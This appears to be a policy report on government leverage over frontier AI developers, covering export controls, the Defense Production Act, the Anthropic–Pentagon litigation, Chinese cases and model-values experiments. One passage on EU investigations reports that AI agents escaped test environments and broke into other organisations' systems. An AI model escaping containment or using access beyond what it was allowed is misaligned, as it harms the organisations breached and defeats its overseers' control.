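Under American export controls, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. *Export* (2016), a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company lets an engineer with only Indian citizenship read controlled source code in San Francisco, it has exported the code to India. The bureau's guidance, *Deemed Exports*, exempts US permanent residents, "protected individuals" such as refugees, and fundamental research that scientists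 ordinarily publish.

Export controls that restrict foreign nationals' access matter a great deal to laboratories that employ people from all over the world. They also give the government an indirect way to stop a release. Few AI services know their customers' nationality, so a company that must exclude all foreigners may have to exclude everyone. Anthropic suspended access for all customers in June 2026, after the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The published definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code, and someone who only types questions into a chatbot doesn't obviously receive either.

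Officials chose this odd tool because American law gives no federal agency a general power to review frontier models and block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, as of 4 December, that would create such a power. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. None of the three is law. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe deployments, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was protecting its own product, but its complaint is reasonable, because officials who have no safety law to apply will use whatever other law they have, with whatever safeguards that law includes.

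The EU has such a process, though its executive, the European Commission, acts mainly after a model is released. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A large developer could afford that, so the power to keep a model out of the European market is probably the stronger threat.

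### Getting at data and models

Each state can obtain information about a developer's users and can legally keep some requests secret. American investigators can use subpoenas, court orders and search warrants. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, these can cover data that an American provider controls in another country, so storing a European customer's conversations in Ireland doesn't by itself put them out of reach. A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer. The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand some basic records, though not the content of messages, without a judge's prior approval, and it can order the recipient not to disclose the request.

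These powers mostly concern customers' data. To learn about the models themselves, the government has used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over private industry for national defence. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the act's information-gathering title that required AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, which is a much weaker demand than requiring them to hand over the weights. His successor rescinded the order, but another president could issue a similar one while the title remains in force.

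China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 has a far wider scope. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for this help. Neither article has an exception for training data or model weights. Some defenders of the law stress the words "in accordance with the law", and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's rights, but a company can't count on a court to enforce these limits against an intelligence agency. The Interim Measures also give regulators the more ordinary power to inspect a provider and make it explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

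In the EU, the Commission can request documents from a provider and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. This power is narrower than China's because the Commission can use it only to check compliance with the Act and investigate serious risks. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence rules have also let European prosecutors order user data directly from a company that offers services in the EU, wherever it keeps the data. The usual deadline is ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

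### Taking over production

American law is unusually explicit about commandeering. Under *Priority in contracts and orders*, a section of the U.S. Code, the president can make a company accept defence orders and put them ahead of all others, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president deems necessary. Officials routinely use the power to put defence orders first, and hardly anyone disputes it. Applied to AI, this power would let the government have its queries processed before other customers' queries.

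The hard cases are government demands for something the developer doesn't sell. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyzes two such demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote it while the Pentagon was threatening to use the Act against Anthropic.

In the milder case, the government wants the existing model without the developer's usage policy, which might rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Officials could argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the weights don't change. The developer could reply that a model without the policy is a product it doesn't offer anyone. A regulation under the Act lets companies reject orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the law is unclear but arguably favours the government,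 because the allocation power is broad.

In the more extreme case, the government wants the company to retrain the model to remove its refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, but the government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. However, the Supreme Court has become suspicious of agencies that claim enormous powers under ambiguous statutes, and forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment by making a company express values it rejects.

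The closest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on a procedural statute that fills gaps in courts' powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Defense Production Act does grant a power to compel production, so the government would start from a stronger position against an AI developer.

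The American government has the clearest right to demand a model as it already exists, and the weakest right to demand changes to the model's values. This gives a developer's value target some protection. But if a usage policy in the contract was all that kept a model out of a surveillance programme, dropping that policy can matter as much as retraining the model.

The Defense Production Act also requires a material to be scarce and essential to national defence before the president can control its general distribution in the civilian market. The condition applies only to that kind of control, so an order aimed at one developer wouldn't obviously trigger it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the condition more broadly, as a limit on any use of these powers.

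The government would have more trouble seizing a data centre. The original Act let it requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Another section of the U.S. Code, *Utilization of industry*, lets the president order articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to fill the orders. A commercial language model would be a poor fit for that class of articles, though one built for the military might fit better.

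China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 obliges organisations and individuals to accept the requisition of civilian resources once the country's leaders have declared a mobilisation. In peacetime the state needs formal powers less, because it can also act through licences, state investors and party committees inside companies. The EU has no general equivalent for AI. Defence and national security are the responsibility of its member states, which have their own requisition laws, so a French frontier developer such as Mistral would be more exposed to demands from the French government than from the EU.

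### Excluding a supplier

A government can also hurt a developer by refusing to buy from it and making its own contractors refuse too. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads this power for information technology, including cloud services. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* sets out the procedure, under which an agency can exclude a company from certain contracts or tell a contractor not to use that company as a subcontractor.

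Under the Act, a supply chain risk is the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the product in order to spy or disrupt. "Any person" includes Americans, so a domestic company can be a supply chain risk. The Act also doesn't let an agency exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned.

When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The definition of a supply chain risk does seem to require some kind of manipulation, and a supplier that openly refuses certain contract terms isn't obviously a saboteur.

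China uses cybersecurity reviews in a similar way. In 2023 its internet regulator said products from Micron, an American chipmaker, had failed one, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. In the European Union, member states make most decisions about which suppliers their governments can trust.

### Regulating other countries' developers

The EU shows that a state can demand a lot of AI developers without having any of its own at the frontier. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. A provider from outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there for the Commission to deal with.

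The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If the investigations go ahead, the Commission may conduct the most thorough official inquiry into American developers' safety practices.

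China also regulates AI services provided from abroad. Under the Interim Measures, if a foreign service available in mainland China breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. The American deemed export rule is similar but works in the other direction, controlling the release of technology to foreigners wherever they are.

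A foreign regulator can still do much less than a home state. The Commission's main leverage is access to its market, and a developer that finds the rules too burdensome can leave. American officials can also order an American developer's engineers to stop work, or go to court near its headquarters. An open-weight model is even harder to regulate once people have downloaded it.

The biggest limitation is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the tests in which the agents escaped outside the Commission's authority. Their argument matters well beyond these two cases, because the most dangerous system in a race to AGI could be one that its developer has never sold and uses only to build the next one. If the exemption covers such a system, Europe could have no say over it, even while regulating almost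 every AI product that its citizens use.

Foreign regulation nevertheless weakens the strong claim about nationality. A developer that wants European customers has to answer some of the same safety questions whether it is based in California or Beijing. If it uses the same tests and safeguards everywhere, people outside Europe benefit too.

### What restrains each government

In the United States, the restraints vary widely between statutes. Under the supply chain law, an agency head normally needs a joint recommendation from two senior officials before excluding a company. The company gets notice and 30 days to respond, and the agency head must then find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency head must also explain the decision to Congress, and the company can challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In an urgent case, the agency can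 act first and give notice later, but it must report to Congress within seven days of the exclusion.

The Pentagon has a parallel power under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, which allows it to limit the disclosure of information about an exclusion. When it does so, the statute bars courts from reviewing its decision. Export controls also have weak safeguards, because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary rules under which companies challenge agencies in court, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

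Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, so Congress can restrain the president by doing nothing. The Act lapsed in 1990–91 and again in late 2025. A stopgap spending law signed in September 2026 extended it only until 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). A bill that passed a House committee by 41 votes to 0 would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president could still meet that condition by declaring a national emergency, which doesn't require Congress's approval.

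A company's right to publish an order may matter as much as its right to sue. Anthropic announced the June export directive on the evening it arrived, so customers, reporters and members of Congress could ask about it immediately. The government withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. A company that receives a national security letter usually can't disclose it. The company can ask a judge to lift the secrecy, but otherwise it may publish only a broad range for the number of letters it has received.

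European and foreign developers both have fairly strong protection against the Commission. They can respond to its findings before it fines them, and they can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission has to protect their trade secrets, but developers are generally free to tell the press about an investigation. The main weakness is that the AI Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for defence or national security. Protection there depends on the member state's own institutions, which differ between countries such as Hungary and Denmark.

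China also has formal restraints. Companies can sue government agencies, and officials publish many draft rules for comment, and the comments sometimes change the rules. The first draft of the Interim Measures, in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version required providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The Chinese government wants a successful AI industry, so companies have some influence when a rule is bad for business.

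They have much less when the party thinks its own security is at stake. Chinese courts work under party leadership, the national legislature doesn't block the leadership's policies, and censors control the press. Someone who leaks state secrets about intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or criminal charges in serious cases. A Chinese developer that received an alarming demand would therefore have few people to tell and no independent court to ask for help.

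The largest legal difference between the United States and China is that an American company can fight many of its government's demands in public. This mainly affects accountability. American officials still have broad powers over AI developers, some of them as alarming as anything in Chinese law. The difference shrinks if officials use a power that lets them act in secret, or if a company decides that fighting would do it too much harm.

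### Pressure that leaves no legal record

The text of a statute doesn't show how often officials threaten to use it. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who observed that "the availability of potential authority" can be enough for officials to get results without invoking the law. A company might give in because a lawsuit would take a year, or because it has other contracts to protect. Officials would then have no need to issue an order, and no court would rule on whether one would have been legal. Vague laws are particularly useful for making such threats because neither side can be sure who would win in court.

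No public record shows that a Chinese intelligence agency has used Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law to obtain a model's weights. This is very weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the same article requires companies to keep such requests secret. American secrecy orders create a similar problem, although outsiders get a little more information from judges, congressional committees and published totals.

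A state can also have less power over developers than its official texts suggest. To evaluate a frontier model properly, the Commission needs skilled staff and enough computing power, which a regulation can't supply by itself. It also has to be willing to risk a trade dispute with the United States. China's regulators depend on companies to run much of the registration test. An American president who ordered an unwilling company to retrain its model would still need the company's engineers to do the work well, and many of them could resign and find another job within a week.

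## Cases of governments putting pressure on their own developers

The US government has twice put heavy public pressure on one of its own frontier developers in 2026, both times on Anthropic. Officials first demanded that the company drop its limits on how the military could use its models, and Anthropic refused. They later demanded that it give fewer people access to the models, and it complied. China has several comparable cases, though outsiders know much less about them.

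### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and had their own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government seemed comfortable with these terms. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Most of these facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

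In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to put Claude on its AI platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its list of restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei spent the winter trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for a job in which a mistake could kill people. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of spying that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would rule out very little. He also offered several times to help the military switch to another supplier.

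On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are inconsistent, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the military to use and essential to it.

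Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The military itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

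Agencies obeyed within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that Friday, and on Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The legal paperwork came later. Michael's four-page memo justifying the decision is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an order from the appeals court in Washington that also gives the 3 March date. Anthropic received the finding on 4 March. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about the latest draft of a contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

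### The Pentagon's argument

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the military would be depending on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He thought the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and became more hostile in the press.

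He later explained two of these complaints in court filings. One concerned a December meeting in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. The other was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion, press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

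The Pentagon denied wanting to carry out mass surveillance or use weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-administration think tank, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

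This is a better argument than the one in the memo. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and few people would want private companies to choose which battles an army may fight. But a company that declines to sell something doesn't control the buyer, and Hegseth himself pointed out that he had other suppliers. The company's position would look more like a veto if Anthropic were the only one able to build such a model, or if every frontier developer adopted the same bans. In either case, it would matter a lot whether Congress had set its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

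### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two places. The older statute covers sabotage and similar acts by an "adversary". The 2018 supply chain law is broader. Companies must challenge exclusions under it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

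In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it a hearing, and misused the older statute, and that no statute let Hegseth order contractors to boycott it. But she wrote that the Pentagon could still choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

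Her decision relied heavily on how a model works after delivery. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the military or a contractor, it can't see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. The two bans were only promises in a contract, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or check whether the military followed them. Faced with this evidence, the government backed away from the claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

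The government's remaining argument was about trust. Its lawyers said they couldn't trust Anthropic after the company criticized the department. They also argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to test like physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This is equally true of current models from Anthropic's competitors, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In April they discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

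The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

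On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. As Bot Mutiny recounts, they reasoned as follows:

- *The definition.* The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. It doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."
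- *Control after delivery.* Anthropic might have no kill switch, but it shapes each new version through training. The military will need new versions, because it can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".
- *Milder measures.* Hegseth didn't have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor. He could make a clean break.
- *Notice.* Any failure to warn Anthropic in advance did no harm, because the company got the evidence on 19 March, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.
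- *Free speech.* The Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but the Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

Katsas also described the danger of an overly constrained model shutting down unexpectedly and causing a military operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the verb "manipulate" in the statute as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought the law didn't apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", words also quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's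 demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both be right about their statutes, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the rulings conflict on motive. Hegseth had tied his threat to a contract term before Amodei publicly refused, which supports Katsas's view. However, the official memo lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason for calling it a risk, and the boycott covers work unrelated to the military, which goes far beyond replacing an unsatisfactory supplier. Both facts support Lin's view. Officials may well have wanted both to get the contract term and to make a public example of Anthropic.

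The majority's point about training has the widest consequences for alignment. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and decides how the next version will behave. If that counts as manipulation, an official who dislikes a model's refusals may have grounds to exclude the company that trained it. A developer could avoid that risk by selling the military a model that refuses fewer requests, but then officials would be influencing the model's values without ordering any retraining.

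On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California decision.

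So far, Anthropic has kept its two bans, and one of the designations remains in force. The company estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. The Pentagon still has access to AI, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the February ban. Amodei told his staff that the safety measures in that deal were "safety theater", though he may be biased because OpenAI is a competitor. Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect on which company's model the military uses than on what the military can do.

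### The export order of June 2026

The second dispute lasted only 18 days. On 12 June the government used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own employees, away from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access to both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after the company agreed to further safeguards.

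Anthropic's different responses make sense given the legal risks. A company may lawfully turn down a contract, even if the customer then retaliates, but ignoring an export order can be a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Anthropic also had less to gain from going to court over the export order. In the Pentagon case, Lin took 17 days to temporarily block the government's measures, which was fast. An injunction that took as long in June would have arrived about when the government backed down, and export controls give a company fewer grounds for a lawsuit.

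Some of the foreign researchers at AI laboratories look for dangerous behaviour in new models. By banning their access, the order would keep them from this work just as officials were demanding better safeguards. A rule written for AI could have exempted them.

The government got more safeguards, so this is the clearest case of American pressure pushing a developer towards caution. It is harder to judge how much safer the models became. An 18-day shutdown gives a company a strong incentive to agree to whatever will end it, whether or not the new measures address the main danger. Anthropic was partly complaining about this when it asked for a process based on technical facts.

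The June order also showed other developers how quickly officials could take a product off the market. In October, Emil Michael threatened to use export controls against laboratories that didn't cooperate with the government. Export controls had recently led to extra safeguards, and his threat made them a general means of getting compliance. A laboratory might cooperate by testing its models more carefully or by removing limits like the two that Anthropic had defended.

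### Ant Group, travel limits and Manus

China's best-known confrontation with a technology company predates the current AI boom and concerned finance. Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Jack Ma, was about to raise around $34 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest stock market listing ever. On 24 October 2020, Ma gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and regulators of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

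Ant gave in immediately and promised to follow the regulators' guidance. The regulators made it reorganise as a financial holding company, which brought it under rules closer to those for banks. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and six months later regulators fined the company about 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion). Ant did not challenge any of these measures in court.

The regulators were reasonably worried that Ant arranged a very large volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so other lenders would have borne most of the losses in a crisis. But they could have raised this months earlier, and they had allowed the listing to proceed until Ma's speech. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing Chinese officials, that Xi Jinping personally decided to stop it. As with Anthropic, officials had a policy argument for acting against a critic they might have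 wanted to punish, and outsiders can't easily tell which motivated them. Anthropic could at least make the government hand over its files and defend its motives before a judge.

The documented pressure on AI companies has mostly concerned people and technology leaving China. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The following month, The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. These accounts rely on unnamed sources and describe private instructions,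 so an engineer who wanted to contest the restrictions would have no published order to challenge in court.

Manus, which makes AI agents for tasks such as research and coding, is the best-documented recent case. It built its product on other companies' models, including Claude, so it isn't a frontier developer. Its Chinese founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

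On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China during the review. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition in a brief published notice and told the parties to withdraw from it. Meta maintained that the deal had complied with the law.

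The Manus case shows that moving a company's headquarters doesn't necessarily change its home state. The founders were Chinese citizens and had done much of their early work in China, so Beijing still had power over them after the company formally became Singaporean. The government was preventing an American company from acquiring Chinese technology and talent, and nothing in the commission's notice suggests that Manus's agents were unsafe.

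Manus and Meta also had little chance of an appeal, because China's foreign investment law makes the result of a security review final. US law is closer to China's on takeovers than in other areas, since US courts can't review a president's decision to block a foreign takeover on national security grounds. A company in the United States can, however, insist on seeing the unclassified evidence and responding to it.

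### Strength, openness and appeal

| Case | Strongest leverage | How the company responded | What outsiders could see | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Exclusion from military supply chains, plus a boycott | Refused, then sued | Most of the dispute, including emails and the official memo | Strong but slow, with one win and one loss |
| June export order | Loss of all access to two products | Obeyed | The order and the outcome, less of the reasoning | Limited |
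| Ant Group | Loss of the listing, then forced restructuring | Obeyed | The official decisions, but not how officials reached them | Weak in practice |
| Travel limits | Control over staff's movements | Mostly obeyed, as far as anyone knows | A few press reports | No published order to contest |
| Manus | Exit bans and a veto on the sale | Cooperated with the review | Short notices and press reports | None from the final decision |

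The US government had more leverage over developers than the country's reputation for free enterprise might suggest. The June order took two products away from every customer, about as much as a Chinese regulator could do by cancelling a registration. The February ban applied well beyond the Pentagon until Lin blocked it. Neither government needed to own the company or win a court case before acting.

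China's advantage is its leverage over individual executives. An executive who can't leave the country has a personal reason to settle, even if the company has a strong legal case. Trump threatened criminal consequences in February, but Amodei could still travel, give interviews and criticise the president. Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months after Ant's listing collapsed.

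The biggest contrast is in openness. Anthropic's lawsuits made officials produce their internal memo and allowed a judge to compare it with the friendly email Michael sent two days later. The docket in Washington lists more than a dozen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed one supporting the government. Employees of Anthropic's competitors could publicly oppose their own defence department in wartime, and it is hard to imagine engineers at Alibaba doing the same for DeepSeek.

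Openness didn't bring a quick remedy. More than eight months after the designation, Anthropic still didn't know whether the government could keep it in place. The right to appeal is most useful to companies that can survive without winning, since a small developer might have run out of money or accepted the Pentagon's terms long before then.

### Whether democratic pressure favoured safety

The American record is mixed. Officials pushed for more safeguards in June, but in February they pushed a developer to drop two limits, one of which was based on its judgement that the model wasn't reliable enough to control weapons. The Pentagon would fairly reply that an unpredictable refusal in combat is also a safety problem. But a careful customer should want to know if a developer thinks its system will make lethal mistakes, and Hegseth responded to that warning with a three-day ultimatum.

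The ban on mass surveillance has more to do with accountability. If Amodei is right that the law hasn't caught up with AI, "all lawful uses" could include methods of surveillance that no legislature has debated. A government that removes this limit gains power over its own voters. Since democracy is supposed to make an American lead safer, advocates of such a lead should worry most about this kind of pressure.

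The courts don't favour safety as such either. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to get a fair hearing. She would presumably have given the same protection to a reckless company that attacked safety rules, and a developer could use the same rights to fight a sensible order to withdraw a dangerous model. Democratic institutions expose bad reasons and slow officials down, which helps when officials are wrong, but the delay is harmful if they are right about an urgent danger.

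China's leverage could also serve either purpose. A government that can halt a huge share sale in a day could probably halt a dangerous training run as fast, if its leaders heard about it in time and understood the danger. The three Chinese cases offer little evidence that they would. Ant's restructuring addressed a real financial risk, but the travel limits and the Manus decision were mainly about keeping secrets, people and technology away from the United States.

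These cases therefore support the modest claim that an American developer has a better chance of resisting a bad government demand, and that the public has a better chance of learning about it. They don't show that American officials make better demands.

### The cases nobody hears about

Even that conclusion rests on a skewed sample, because cases where a company complies quietly usually go unreported. A dispute becomes public when the company resists, when it has to explain an interruption to its customers, or when the other side of a deal is foreign.

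The country with more publicized conflicts could easily be the one where developers have more freedom. Suppose, for example, that officials in each of two countries make 100 demands of AI developers. In the first country, companies resist 10 of them and the press finds out about 9. In the second, they resist 2 and the press finds out about 1. A reader would see nine times as many conflicts in the first country, although both governments made the same number of demands.

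The sample is also narrow. Both American cases involve Anthropic, an unusually stubborn company that talks about AI risk more than most and had enough money for two lawsuits. These cases are therefore very weak evidence of how the typical American developer responds to pressure. The other suppliers that Hegseth mentioned may have seen no problem with the Pentagon's terms, or they may have had concerns and decided that the contract was worth more, and their silence doesn't show which.

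Good outcomes as well as bad ones can go unnoticed when developers comply quietly. A developer that agrees to a sensible government request for another month of testing won't sue, so lawsuits overrepresent demands that companies dislike. This bias could make democratic pressure look worse for safety than it is. But companies may also give in before anyone asks. For example, after the September ruling and Michael's threat in October, a developer's lawyers might advise against writing a ban on autonomous weapons into its next contract.

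## Experiments comparing the values of models from different countries

A developer can yield to government pressure without disclosing it, but outsiders can still test its models. Several research teams have asked Chinese and American models the same questions. The models mostly give similar answers to general moral questions, but they differ sharply on Chinese politics, and Chinese models often decline to answer questions about it.

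These experiments test whether models pick up the values of the country where they are developed. If Chinese models did so consistently, a Chinese AGI would probably have a different value target from an American one.

### General moral questions

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Claude, Gemini and GPT. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other was 19 items from the World Values Survey, which ask whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. The researchers ran each questionnaire 20 times on every model and compared the average answers with those of Chinese and American people, about 1,000 for the first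 questionnaire and 5,200 for the second.

Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first rescaled each set of answers to an average of zero. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's answers and each person's. The similarity is 1 if two sets of answers follow the same pattern, 0 if the patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

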